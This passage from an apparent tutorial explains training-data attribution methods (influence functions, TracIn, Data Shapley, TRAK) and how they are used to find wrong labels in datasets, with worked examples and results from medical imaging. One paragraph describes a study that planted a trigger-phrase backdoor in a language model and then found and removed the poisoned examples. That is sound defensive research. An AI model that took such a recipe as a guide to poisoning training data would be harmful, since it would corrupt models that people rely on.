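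When $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters differ from the old ones by a small step $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. Over that step the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, dropping the terms smaller than $\epsilon$ leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_i) \approx 0$, and therefore

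$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_i)$$

The example's gradient shows which way it pulls the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in their values. The parameters move far in directions that the other examples barely constrain, and very little in directions where moving would raise the loss on many of them.

By the chain rule, the loss on the test case changes at the rate

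$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_i)$$

This is the influence score. A positive score means that extra weight on the example would raise the test loss, so the example is harmful. Multiplying the score by $-1/n$ estimates how much deleting the example would change the test loss. Some papers reverse the sign, so the convention is worth checking before reading a ranked list.

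### Five values, one of them wrong

A model with one parameter illustrates the method. Suppose a clinic records the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, where the 6 is an error, and fits a single number $\theta$ with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The best fit is the mean, $\theta = 2$. The gradient for a value $y$ is $\theta - y$, which at this fit is $-4$ for the 6 and $1$ for each of the others. The second derivative is always 1, so $H = 1$.

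The predicted shift from removing the 6 is $-\left(-\frac{1}{5}\right)(1)(-4) = -0.8$. The exact shift is $-1$, because the remaining values have a mean of 1. The estimate falls short because $H$ still includes the removed value. For a mean, the exact shift is always $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so the gap matters with five values but is negligible with 50,000.

A value's self-influence is its influence when it also serves as the test case. For the 6 this gives $-(-4)(1)(-4) = -16$, and for each 1 it gives $-1$. A reviewer who sorted the values by the size of their self-influence would therefore look at the wrong value, the 6, first. Koh and Liang used the same ranking to find deliberately mislabelled emails in a spam dataset.

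The approximation weakens if we change the example in either of two ways. If the clinic uses the model on a new case whose true value is 1, the loss is 0.5. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower this loss by 0.8, which is more than the entire loss, because it treats the curved loss as a straight line. If someone instead enters the 6 twice, the mean is 2.67. Removing one copy lowers the mean by 0.67, and removing both lowers it by 1.67, more than twice as much, but the influence estimates for the two copies add up to only 1.11. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that summed influence scores also usually understate the effect of removing a group of related examples in real datasets, although they tend to rank groups in roughly the right order.

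### Making the calculation affordable

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store and invert. Koh and Liang get round this by computing a single vector for each test case:

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_{\text{test}})$$

The influence of any training example is then $-s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_i)$, which takes one gradient and one product of two vectors. Finding $s_{\text{test}}$ does not require $H$ itself, only products of $H$ with a vector, and each training example's part of such a product costs about as much as a gradient. One way to use these products is a method called LiSSA. It starts with $r_0 = v$, where $v$ is the test gradient, and repeats

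$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H_j)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian on one or a few randomly chosen examples. If the loss is scaled so that the sequence settles, it settles where $Hr = v$, which is the vector wanted.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that LiSSA often needs thousands of repetitions. A newer alternative, EK-FAC, approximates each network layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, which a computer can handle directly. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models, but their argument assumes that EK-FAC identifies the directions of curvature exactly and errs only in how strong the curvature is along them.

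The derivation also assumes that the training loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate the last two assumptions. A common fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. The constant is hard to choose because the correct influence values are rarely available to tune it against.

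The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, and for the 500 most influential ones the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. For a network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the retraining started from the already trained parameters rather than from scratch. Later work found that scores for deep networks can be unstable. As Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise it, Bae and colleagues' explanation is that influence functions for deep networks approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

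### Following the training run

TracIn uses the history of training instead of the curvature of the loss at the end of training. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from an ideal case in which each training step uses one example, and they credit that example with the resulting drop in test loss. The credits from all steps add up to the total drop in test loss over training.

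Recording every step is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals. At each of $k$ checkpoints it multiplies the two gradients and weights the result by the step size $\eta_t$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_{\text{test}})$$

A positive score means that training on the example lowered the test loss, the opposite of the sign convention above. The method doesn't need a Hessian, and the model need not have finished training. It does require computing a gradient for every example at every checkpoint and storing the checkpoints.

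The choice of checkpoints affects the score, as the five values show. Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ and ends at $\theta = 2$, and the new case is again a 1. At the start, the wrong value scores $(-6)(-1) = 6$, because it moves the parameter towards 1 faster than any correct value does. At the end it scores $(-4)(1) = -4$, because it now moves the parameter away from 1. With equal step sizes the total is 2, the same as for each correct value. So an error can look helpful when the score covers a period in which almost any example would have improved the model.

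In a test on CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label that a trained model scored highest. TracIn's ranking by self-influence put more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures in the first fifth of the list. Influence functions and representer points, described below, each put fewer than half there. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the result doesn't show how they compare at their best. TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps.

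TracIn also shares a weakness with other gradient methods. Examples the model gets wrong have large gradients, so they can rank high for many unrelated test cases. Pruthi and colleagues removed such examples from their lists before looking for patterns. Doing so would hinder a search for wrong labels, because mislabeled examples are often among those removed.

### Dividing credit among examples

If a dataset contains two copies of a scan, deleting either may change nothing, and leave-one-out retraining then gives both a score of zero even if the model depends on having one of them. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, avoids this by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Let $v(S)$ be the performance of a model trained only on the subset $S$. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over subsets $S$ of the other examples:

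$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{z_i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The binomial term gives every subset size equal weight. If either copy of the scan alone would improve performance by one unit, and adding the other would improve it no further, each copy receives half a unit.

With $n$ training examples, an exact calculation could take $2^n$ training runs. The usual approximation puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time and retrains after each addition. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it typically takes about $n$ such orderings, or $n^2$ runs. A faster but less accurate variant replaces each run with a single pass of one-step updates. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the most similar training examples, an exact formula takes little more computation than sorting the data. Analysts can apply this formula to a neural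 network's internal representations, using the nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for the network.

The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, which is debatable. Later work found that an example's contributions to large subsets are noisier than those to small ones, and proposed giving small subsets more weight. Small subsets also make some deliberately planted bad examples easier to detect. A high Shapley value doesn't mean that deleting the example from the full dataset would change a particular prediction.

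### The last layer and similarity search

Representer points explain only the last layer of a network, which is much simpler than the rest. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers $f$, its representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum $\theta^\top f$ as the score for a class. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for the weights gives

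$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda n} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \hat y_i}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's score for example $i$. The score for a test case is therefore exactly $\sum_i \alpha_i \, f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}}$, with one term for each training example. An example has a large term if its representation resembles that of the test case and the loss still pushes hard on its score.

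This method takes one vector product per example and runs several orders of magnitude faster than influence functions. It requires retraining the last layer until it converges, which ordinary training rarely achieves. It also misses effects in earlier layers, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found that some attacks on training data were visible only in a network's first layer. Because $\alpha_i$ is large for badly fitted examples, different test cases from the same class can get almost the same list of training examples.

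Similarity search is simpler still. It ranks training examples by how close their representations are to the test case's, and it needs no gradients or labels. A reviewer can use it to see which examples a model treats as alike, such as two X-rays with the same tag. It is less reliable for finding which examples caused a prediction. Koh and Liang examined a network that correctly classified a picture of a fish, and found that some of the training pictures that helped most were of dogs that looked nothing like it. They also found training digits that made the model less confident about a test digit of the same class.

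### Retraining on random subsets

Training a few thousand models on random subsets of the data is a compromise between retraining once per example and not retraining at all, because each run provides information about every example. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the average test loss of the models trained with it and those trained without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, far fewer than the one per picture that leave-one-out retraining requires. Averaging over many models also reduces the noise from random starting points, so the result describes the training procedure rather than one particular model.

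Datamodels fit a regression to the same kind of runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps: train many models on random subsets, record each one's output on the test case, and fit

$$\text{output}(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}[z_i \in S]$$

where the indicator is 1 if example $i$ was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $w_i$ is the example's influence. This makes it easy to predict the effect of removing a whole group, but the effects of examples may not add up, as the two copies of the 6 showed.

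TRAK approximates datamodels with far fewer training runs. It treats a trained network as linear in its parameters, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection (to 20,480 numbers in Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests), estimates influence from the compressed gradients, and averages the result over a few models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that these shortcuts can rank examples quite differently from their true influence, but that TRAK can still separate examples with large influence from those with small influence. That is often enough for a reviewer who inspects only the top of the list.

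To check such scores, researchers usually train models on random subsets of the training data and compute the rank correlation between the models' actual behavior and the behavior the scores predicted. Vary and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.464 for EK-FAC scores averaged over ten copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The scores are informative, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. Each subset in this test omitted half the data, so the result is better evidence about large removals than about the deletion of one record.

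### Why the methods disagree

Two methods can rank the same examples differently because one is inaccurate or because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by defining influence through three choices: the behaviour to explain (such as the loss or the score of one class), the intervention on the training example (such as deleting it or raising its weight), and the training process that follows (such as full retraining or a single further step). Leave-one-out retraining combines deletion with full retraining. Influence functions combine a tiny change in weight with a return to the nearest optimum. TracIn adds up the effects of single steps along the training run.

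To rule out inaccuracy, Li and colleagues first used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that they could compute most of these quantities almost exactly. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Comparison | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and score of the correct class | 0.41 |
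| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.75 |
| Intervention | Deletion and a very small change of weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Deletion and a large change of weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

The last row compares the core of TracIn with the core of influence functions. The two rankings were almost unrelated across all candidates, but their top 5% overlapped by 38%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A small neural network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for behaviour and training process, but deletion and reweighting produced unrelated rankings at both scales tested. When Li and colleagues instead held all three choices fixed, the approximations became less accurate as the change to the model grew.

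They then tested how much the choice of behaviour matters for finding wrong labels. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 20% of them randomly mislabelled, and ranked the pictures by how much they were estimated to harm the network's performance on 5,000 other pictures with trusted labels. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if all the wrong labels come first. Random order scored 0.198 and similarity search 0.216.

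| Method | Loss | Score of correct class | Margin over best wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product at the end of training | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Measuring the score of the correct class instead of the loss raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered the influence function's from 0.535 to 0.421. A comparison based on loss alone would have favoured the influence function, even though TracIn had the best result in the table. TracIn did best with the class score at all five noise rates, from 5% to 40%, and on all four network designs. The influence function did much worse on two of the other designs, with best results of 0.307 and 0.237.

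Removing the 10% of pictures that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the class score and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Smaller differences are weak evidence. Removing only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, even where more than 99% of those pictures had wrong labels, which suggests that noise between training runs outweighed the benefit. The wrong labels were random, unlike the consistent errors that radiologists might make.

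For the remaining experiments, Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions. In one experiment, 500 of the training answers were wrong and another 500 had an explanation copied from a different question. The best behaviour to measure depended on the type of error. For finding wrong answers, the model's score or margin for the answer gave an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, close to chance. The explanation loss worked better for finding wrong explanations, where a simple gradient product reached 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

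In the other experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They paired a trigger phrase in one type of context with a wrong answer in 500 training examples. Another 500 had the phrase in a harmless context with the right answer. The trained model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of triggered questions. TracIn found the harmful examples with an average precision of 0.872 when it used the answer's score, but only 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. TRAK reached at most 0.193. After they removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model, it gave the planted answer to 5.3% of triggered questions, compared with 5.0% when they removed the 500 harmful examples. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

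This success depended on already having an example of the failure. When the test question lacked the trigger, or when the measured answer was the correct one, TracIn's average precision was at most 0.309. It also varied between models, from 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor less firmly. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain similarity search did better than TracIn, at 0.626.

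Li and colleagues raised the average precision of similarity search from 0.100 to as much as 0.984 in the wrong-answer experiment by adding information about the training error and the behaviour under study. Neither addition helped much alone. On the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the same additions raised average precision only to 0.337. Plain similarity search is therefore weak partly because it leaves out this information and partly because of how it compares examples.

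### Choosing a method

All of these methods need the training data, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. For someone who has the data, the choice of method also depends on how many predictions need explaining. Retraining takes a lot of computation at first, but the stored models can then explain further predictions with little more. Influence functions need no retraining, but they require a new $s_{\text{test}}$ for each prediction, which has taken several hours to compute in some large networks. Retraining can therefore take less computation overall when there are many predictions to explain.

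| Method | Question it suits | Access needed besides the training data | Model size it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | What if this example were missing? | Ability to retrain | Small models that train in seconds |
| Influence functions | What if this example counted slightly more or less? | Final parameters, gradients and curvature | Most accurate for small, simple models; large networks need approximations such as EK-FAC |
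| TracIn | Did training on this example help or hurt along the way? | Checkpoints and gradients | Large networks, including language models |
| Data Shapley | What does this example add, on average, to datasets of any size? | Ability to retrain many times | Small models, or a nearest-neighbour stand-in |
| Representer points | Which examples make up the last layer's score? | Representations and a retrained last layer | Large networks, if the last layer shows the problem |
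| Similarity search | Which examples does the model treat as alike? | Representations | Any size |
| Datamodels | What if a group of examples were missing? | Ability to train thousands of models | Small and medium networks |
| TRAK | Which few examples matter most? | Gradients from a few trained models | Medium and large networks |

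## Finding wrong labels

To look for wrong labels, a developer scores every training example by how suspicious its label is and asks experts to check the examples, starting with the most suspicious. The experts correct the errors they find, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. Retraining helps because wrong labels distort the model that produces the scores. For example, a group of wrongly labelled scans can make another error of the same kind look normal.

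Repeated passes also improve the definitions that reviewers work with. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's validation images and concluded that nobody can finish a job of that size in one pass, because people discover some errors and unclear class definitions only while annotating.

### What a ranking saves

Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 records (5%) have wrong labels, and its experts have time to check 500 records. If 60% of the top 500 records in the ranking have wrong labels, the experts find 300 of the errors. If they check 500 records at random, they find about 25.

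This assumes that the experts are always right. Let $p$ be the share of checked labels that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong labels that an expert misses, and $f$ the share of correct labels that the expert changes by mistake. In a two-class task, checking $k$ records lowers the number of wrong labels by

$$k\,[\,p(1-m) - (1-p)f\,]$$

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured $m$ for one annotator by mixing in images whose true labels were known, and found that the annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels. With that value and an assumed $f$ of 10%, checking the ranked list removes 193 errors instead of 300. Random checking adds about 30 errors, because the experts spoil more labels than they fix. At these error rates, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 12% of the checked labels are wrong. The experts should then stop, or change a label only when a second expert agrees.

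A random sample is still the best way to estimate how many labels are wrong overall, since the records at the top of a ranking are not typical of the data. The sample should be fairly large. If experts find 10 wrong labels in 200 random records, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 9%.

### Scores for suspicious labels

The simplest score is the training loss. In most classifiers it is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A large network can memorise wrong labels, which makes their loss small, so developers compute the loss with a model that did not train on the example, or measure it early in training.

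Other scores follow each example throughout training. One of them, area under the margin (AUM), is among the methods that Goswami and colleagues compared. If $s_t(k)$ is the network's score for class $k$ at step $t$ and $y_i$ is the recorded label, then

$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s_t(y_i) - \max_{k \neq y_i} s_t(k)\right]$$

Similar examples help the network learn a correct label, so the margin soon becomes positive. If the label is wrong, they pull the network towards the true class until it memorises the exception, which keeps the average margin low.

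Self-influence combines the model's disagreement with how unusual the input is. For two-class logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formulas give it the size

$$(1-\hat p_i)^2 \; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

The first factor grows as the model's probability for the recorded label falls. The second is large when few other examples resemble the input. If two scans have the same loss, the less typical one ranks higher because its label affects the model more.

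If experts have checked a small set of cases, the developer can instead rank training examples by how much they harm predictions on that set. This favours errors that affect those cases and can miss errors that affect only patients unlike them. The developer can also use SimiFeat, which needs no trained classifier. It compares each example's label with the labels of the most similar examples and flags the label if it disagrees with theirs.

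### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates how many labels are wrong as well as which ones. The method starts from predictions for examples the model has not seen. To get these, the developer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains on three, predicts labels for the fourth, and rotates until every example has a prediction.

Each class $j$ then gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the examples recorded as $j$:

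$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j; x)$$

The method counts an example as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If the example reaches several thresholds, the method picks the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds keep examples from being counted in the wrong class because the model is overconfident about that class.

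Suppose a hospital has 600 scans recorded as healthy and 400 recorded as pneumonia, with thresholds of 90% for healthy and 70% for pneumonia. If the model gives a scan recorded as healthy a 75% chance of pneumonia, the scan counts as a likely error. A scan with a 60% chance of pneumonia reaches neither threshold. The method counts the scans that reach a threshold, then scales up the counts for each recorded class so that they total 600 for healthy and 400 for pneumonia.

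| Recorded label | Likely healthy | Likely pneumonia | Healthy, scaled | Pneumonia, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (600) | 450 | 50 | 540 | 60 |
| Pneumonia (400) | 20 | 300 | 25 | 375 |

An estimated 85 labels (8.5%) are wrong. The developer can review the 60 scans recorded as healthy that have the lowest probability of being healthy, and the 25 recorded as pneumonia that have the lowest probability of pneumonia.

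The table can also show that the classes are badly defined. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. An expert who corrected these labels one at a time would miss that the two classes overlap.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The predicted probabilities must be close enough to ideal ones, and each label must be given more often to true members of its class than to members of any other class. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If radiologists miss pneumonia mainly in scarred lungs, that assumption fails, and the estimated number of wrong labels can be inaccurate too.

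### Showing the reviewer a conflicting example

A ranked list of suspect labels doesn't show an expert why a particular label might be wrong. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a method that also shows the expert a training example that conflicts with the suspect label. The method suits a dataset that grows over time, such as a hospital's incoming records.

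When a new example arrives with label $\tilde y$, CINCER computes the gap between the probability of the model's preferred class $\hat y$ and that of the recorded label:

$$\mu = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\tilde y \mid x)$$

If the gap is below a threshold, 0.2 in the experiments, the example enters the training set unchanged. Otherwise CINCER looks for a counter-example, the training example whose removal would most raise the model's probability for the suspicious label. Teso and colleagues show that, for a model trained with the usual classification loss, this is the training example with the largest harmful influence score on the new example. They found ordinary influence functions unstable on noisy data, so they replaced the Hessian with the related Fisher information matrix and computed it only for the network's last layer.

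CINCER uses only counter-examples whose recorded label matches the model's prediction, which makes the pair of examples easier to interpret. Suppose a new scan is labelled "healthy", the model predicts pneumonia, and the counter-example is an old scan labelled "pneumonia". If the old scan does show pneumonia, the new label is probably wrong. If the old scan shows healthy lungs, its label is wrong and probably contributed to the model's prediction, so the expert should correct the old label instead. Methods that check only new records would leave that error in place.

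Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets, including breast cancer records and handwritten digits, after giving 20% of the training examples random wrong labels. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than versions that showed no counter-example or deleted the counter-example instead of correcting it. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its queries involved no wrong label. About a third of its corrections were to counter-examples. The experiments did not test whether people understood the pairs or made better decisions with them.

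### Tests with planted errors

Most evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which researchers change correct labels and test how many of the changes the methods can find. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails, each marked as spam or not, and trained logistic regression on the words. They then simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected the flipped labels. Over 40 repeats with different flips, checking in this order found errors and restored test accuracy faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

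Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, mislabelled images from only one class, as a biased annotator might. They took about 5,800 fours and 5,900 nines from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a small network and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network got wrong. Flagging the images above one cut-off caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others, so about 96% of the flagged images had wrong labels.

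Jørgensen and colleagues then tried CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative and trained a network with 11 million parameters. Images with flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but many other images also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray shown in detail, 3 of the 10 most harmful training images had flipped labels, which is weak evidence because it covers only ten images for a single prediction. They compare this result with the 20% expected by chance, but flipped labels made up less than 20% of the whole training set because only positive labels were flipped.

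Jørgensen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker result: the network may not have learned the images well, and they calculated curvature only for its last layer. A likely third reason is that many of CheXpert's original labels are disputed by radiologists. Some high-scoring images whose labels the experiment had not flipped may already have been mislabeled, but the experiment counted them as false alarms.

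Planted errors are usually easier to find than real ones. A random flip labels a clear picture of a nine as a "four" while thousands of similar nines keep the right label, so the contradiction is obvious. Real annotators make mistakes mostly on blurred, rare or ambiguous cases, where the model is also uncertain. They also tend to repeat the same mistake, which gives the model a pattern to learn. In Goswami and colleagues' benchmark, errors whose probability depended on the case were harder to detect than errors spread evenly.

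The same benchmark shows that a summary score can easily make a detector look better than it is. It ranked SimiFeat first, CINCER close behind and confident learning last, using an F1 score weighted by the number of correct and incorrect labels. Most labels were correct, so the score depended mostly on recognising those. Averaged over planted error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 75.8 out of 100. With evenly spread errors, AUM scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets. On a set of pneumonia X-rays, AUM, CINCER and SimiFeat all scored between 74 and 76. For a developer who can review only a fixed number of examples, a more useful measure is the share of the detector's top few hundred examples that are mislabelled.

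### Error rates in real datasets

Popular benchmarks have fewer wrong labels than some medical datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular benchmarks. It used confident learning to flag labels that were probably wrong, and people then checked them. The estimate is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag.

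Label error rates can be much higher among examples that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 47% of the labels are wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that models tend to misclassify. A developer who collects a model's failures to build a "difficult" test set should check those labels first.

Large X-ray collections get most of their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Each sample had 20 images for each of six labels. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist agreed with.

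| Recorded label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, the radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and about half of the CheXpert ones. The six labels are not equally common in the full collections, so these figures do not give the error rates there. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on roughly 20% of the images, mostly because one saw the recorded disease and the other saw nothing or could not tell. Some of the apparent errors are therefore cases where a single image is not enough to tell whether the label is right.

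The most thorough test on real errors, *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), uses Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. The dataset's creators took each image's label, one of 114 diagnoses, from the captions of online atlases. Medically trained crowd workers judged whether each label was clearly wrong, with instructions to accept any diagnosis that was merely unlikely. By this cautious standard, 32% of the labels were wrong.

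Automatic methods barely helped to find the wrong labels. Confident learning scored an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The best method, SelfClean, which compares images by features learned without labels, reached 0.58. A team that checked the top 100 images ranked by any of these methods would have found at most 35 errors, compared with about 32 in a random 100.

These results may be too pessimistic, because the reference answers were uncertain. Three dermatologists who reviewed 400 of the images agreed only moderately, and their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67% of them. Gröger and colleagues also ran their methods on CIFAR-10N, a set of everyday pictures labelled by ordinary people, with 9.1% of the labels wrong. SelfClean again did best, with an average precision of 0.134, compared with 0.091 for random order. So wrong labels are hard to find outside medicine too,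 although the study did not test influence scores.

### Rare cases and recurring outliers

A correct example can look suspicious because it is rare. In the clinic that recorded the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the 6 would have the same self-influence whether it was an error or a correct measurement from an unusual patient. The X-rays that Jørgensen and colleagues found most harmful included scans with odd patterns or artefacts as well as scans with flipped labels. If experts see only the scan and a suspicion score, they may wrongly relabel the few records from which the model could learn about a rare disease.

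Automatically deleting examples flagged as mislabeled is even riskier. In Goswami and colleagues' benchmark, a model trained on the pneumonia X-rays with no planted errors had an F1 score of 56.0 out of 100. After confident learning removed the examples it flagged, the score fell to 25.2. The other three methods changed the score by one point or less. Confident learning had probably removed many correct examples, which a human reviewer could have kept.

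Outliers cause a different problem when a developer starts from a single wrong prediction and looks for the training examples behind it. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same few examples came up for many unrelated predictions. In a task of telling dogs from fish, these were mostly ambiguous pictures with a high loss. Such an example may have a wrong label, but the developer learns little from it about the prediction being investigated.

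Suppressing these outliers has a drawback. RelatIF, a variant of influence functions, penalises examples that affect the whole model. To test whether methods still found the true cause of a prediction, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling all French messages as spam. They measured the share of examples in each explanation that fell under the rule behind the prediction. The table gives results for explanations containing five examples each.

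| Method | Overlap between explanations of two random images | Share of examples that fell under the planted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF | 0.03 | 0.30 |

RelatIF gave the most varied explanations but often missed the rule, because it filtered out the messages that followed or broke it for their high loss. The ranking of methods may not hold for other tasks, since these two were small and TracIn has done much better elsewhere. A practical compromise is to list the training examples that recur across many explanations, have an expert check each one once, and then read the remaining examples for what is specific to each prediction.

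### Errors that leave no outlier

All of these scores flag labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so they fail when the wrong labels are consistent with one another. Once a model has learned from radiologists to call infected, scarred lungs healthy, the wrong labels have a low loss, and the most similar scans have the same wrong label. If one radiologist had diagnosed such a patient correctly, the scores would flag that correct label as the likely error.

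Software that labels X-rays by reading their reports can make the same mistake on every report with similar wording. Rafferty and Rajan show a report on a patient with fever who was X-rayed to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of it, but the software recorded pneumonia because the word appeared in the text. Teso and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of whole groups of examples when errors are systematic, but they did not test this.

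Random checks within each class find consistent errors more dependably. Rafferty and Rajan checked only 20 images per label, without a model, and found that lung cancer was among the least reliable labels in both collections. Developers can also sample by annotator, hospital or labelling rule, since a consistent mistake usually comes from one of these. Reviewers need to work from the images or other original evidence, because repeating the original labelling procedure will repeat its errors.

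Even this won't expose a proxy label if the reviewers check only whether each value is accurate, because every cost recorded for the care-management algorithm could have been correct.

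## Finding shortcuts

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation even if every label is right, so checking labels will not reveal one. The developer has to find out which features the model uses and whether those features are relevant to the task. This is fairly easy when someone already suspects a particular cue, such as a hospital's metal tag. Otherwise, the developer has to come up with candidate cues and then test each one.

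### Testing a suspected cue

The first step is to count how often the cue occurs with each label. If it is more common in one class, the model may have learned to rely on it.

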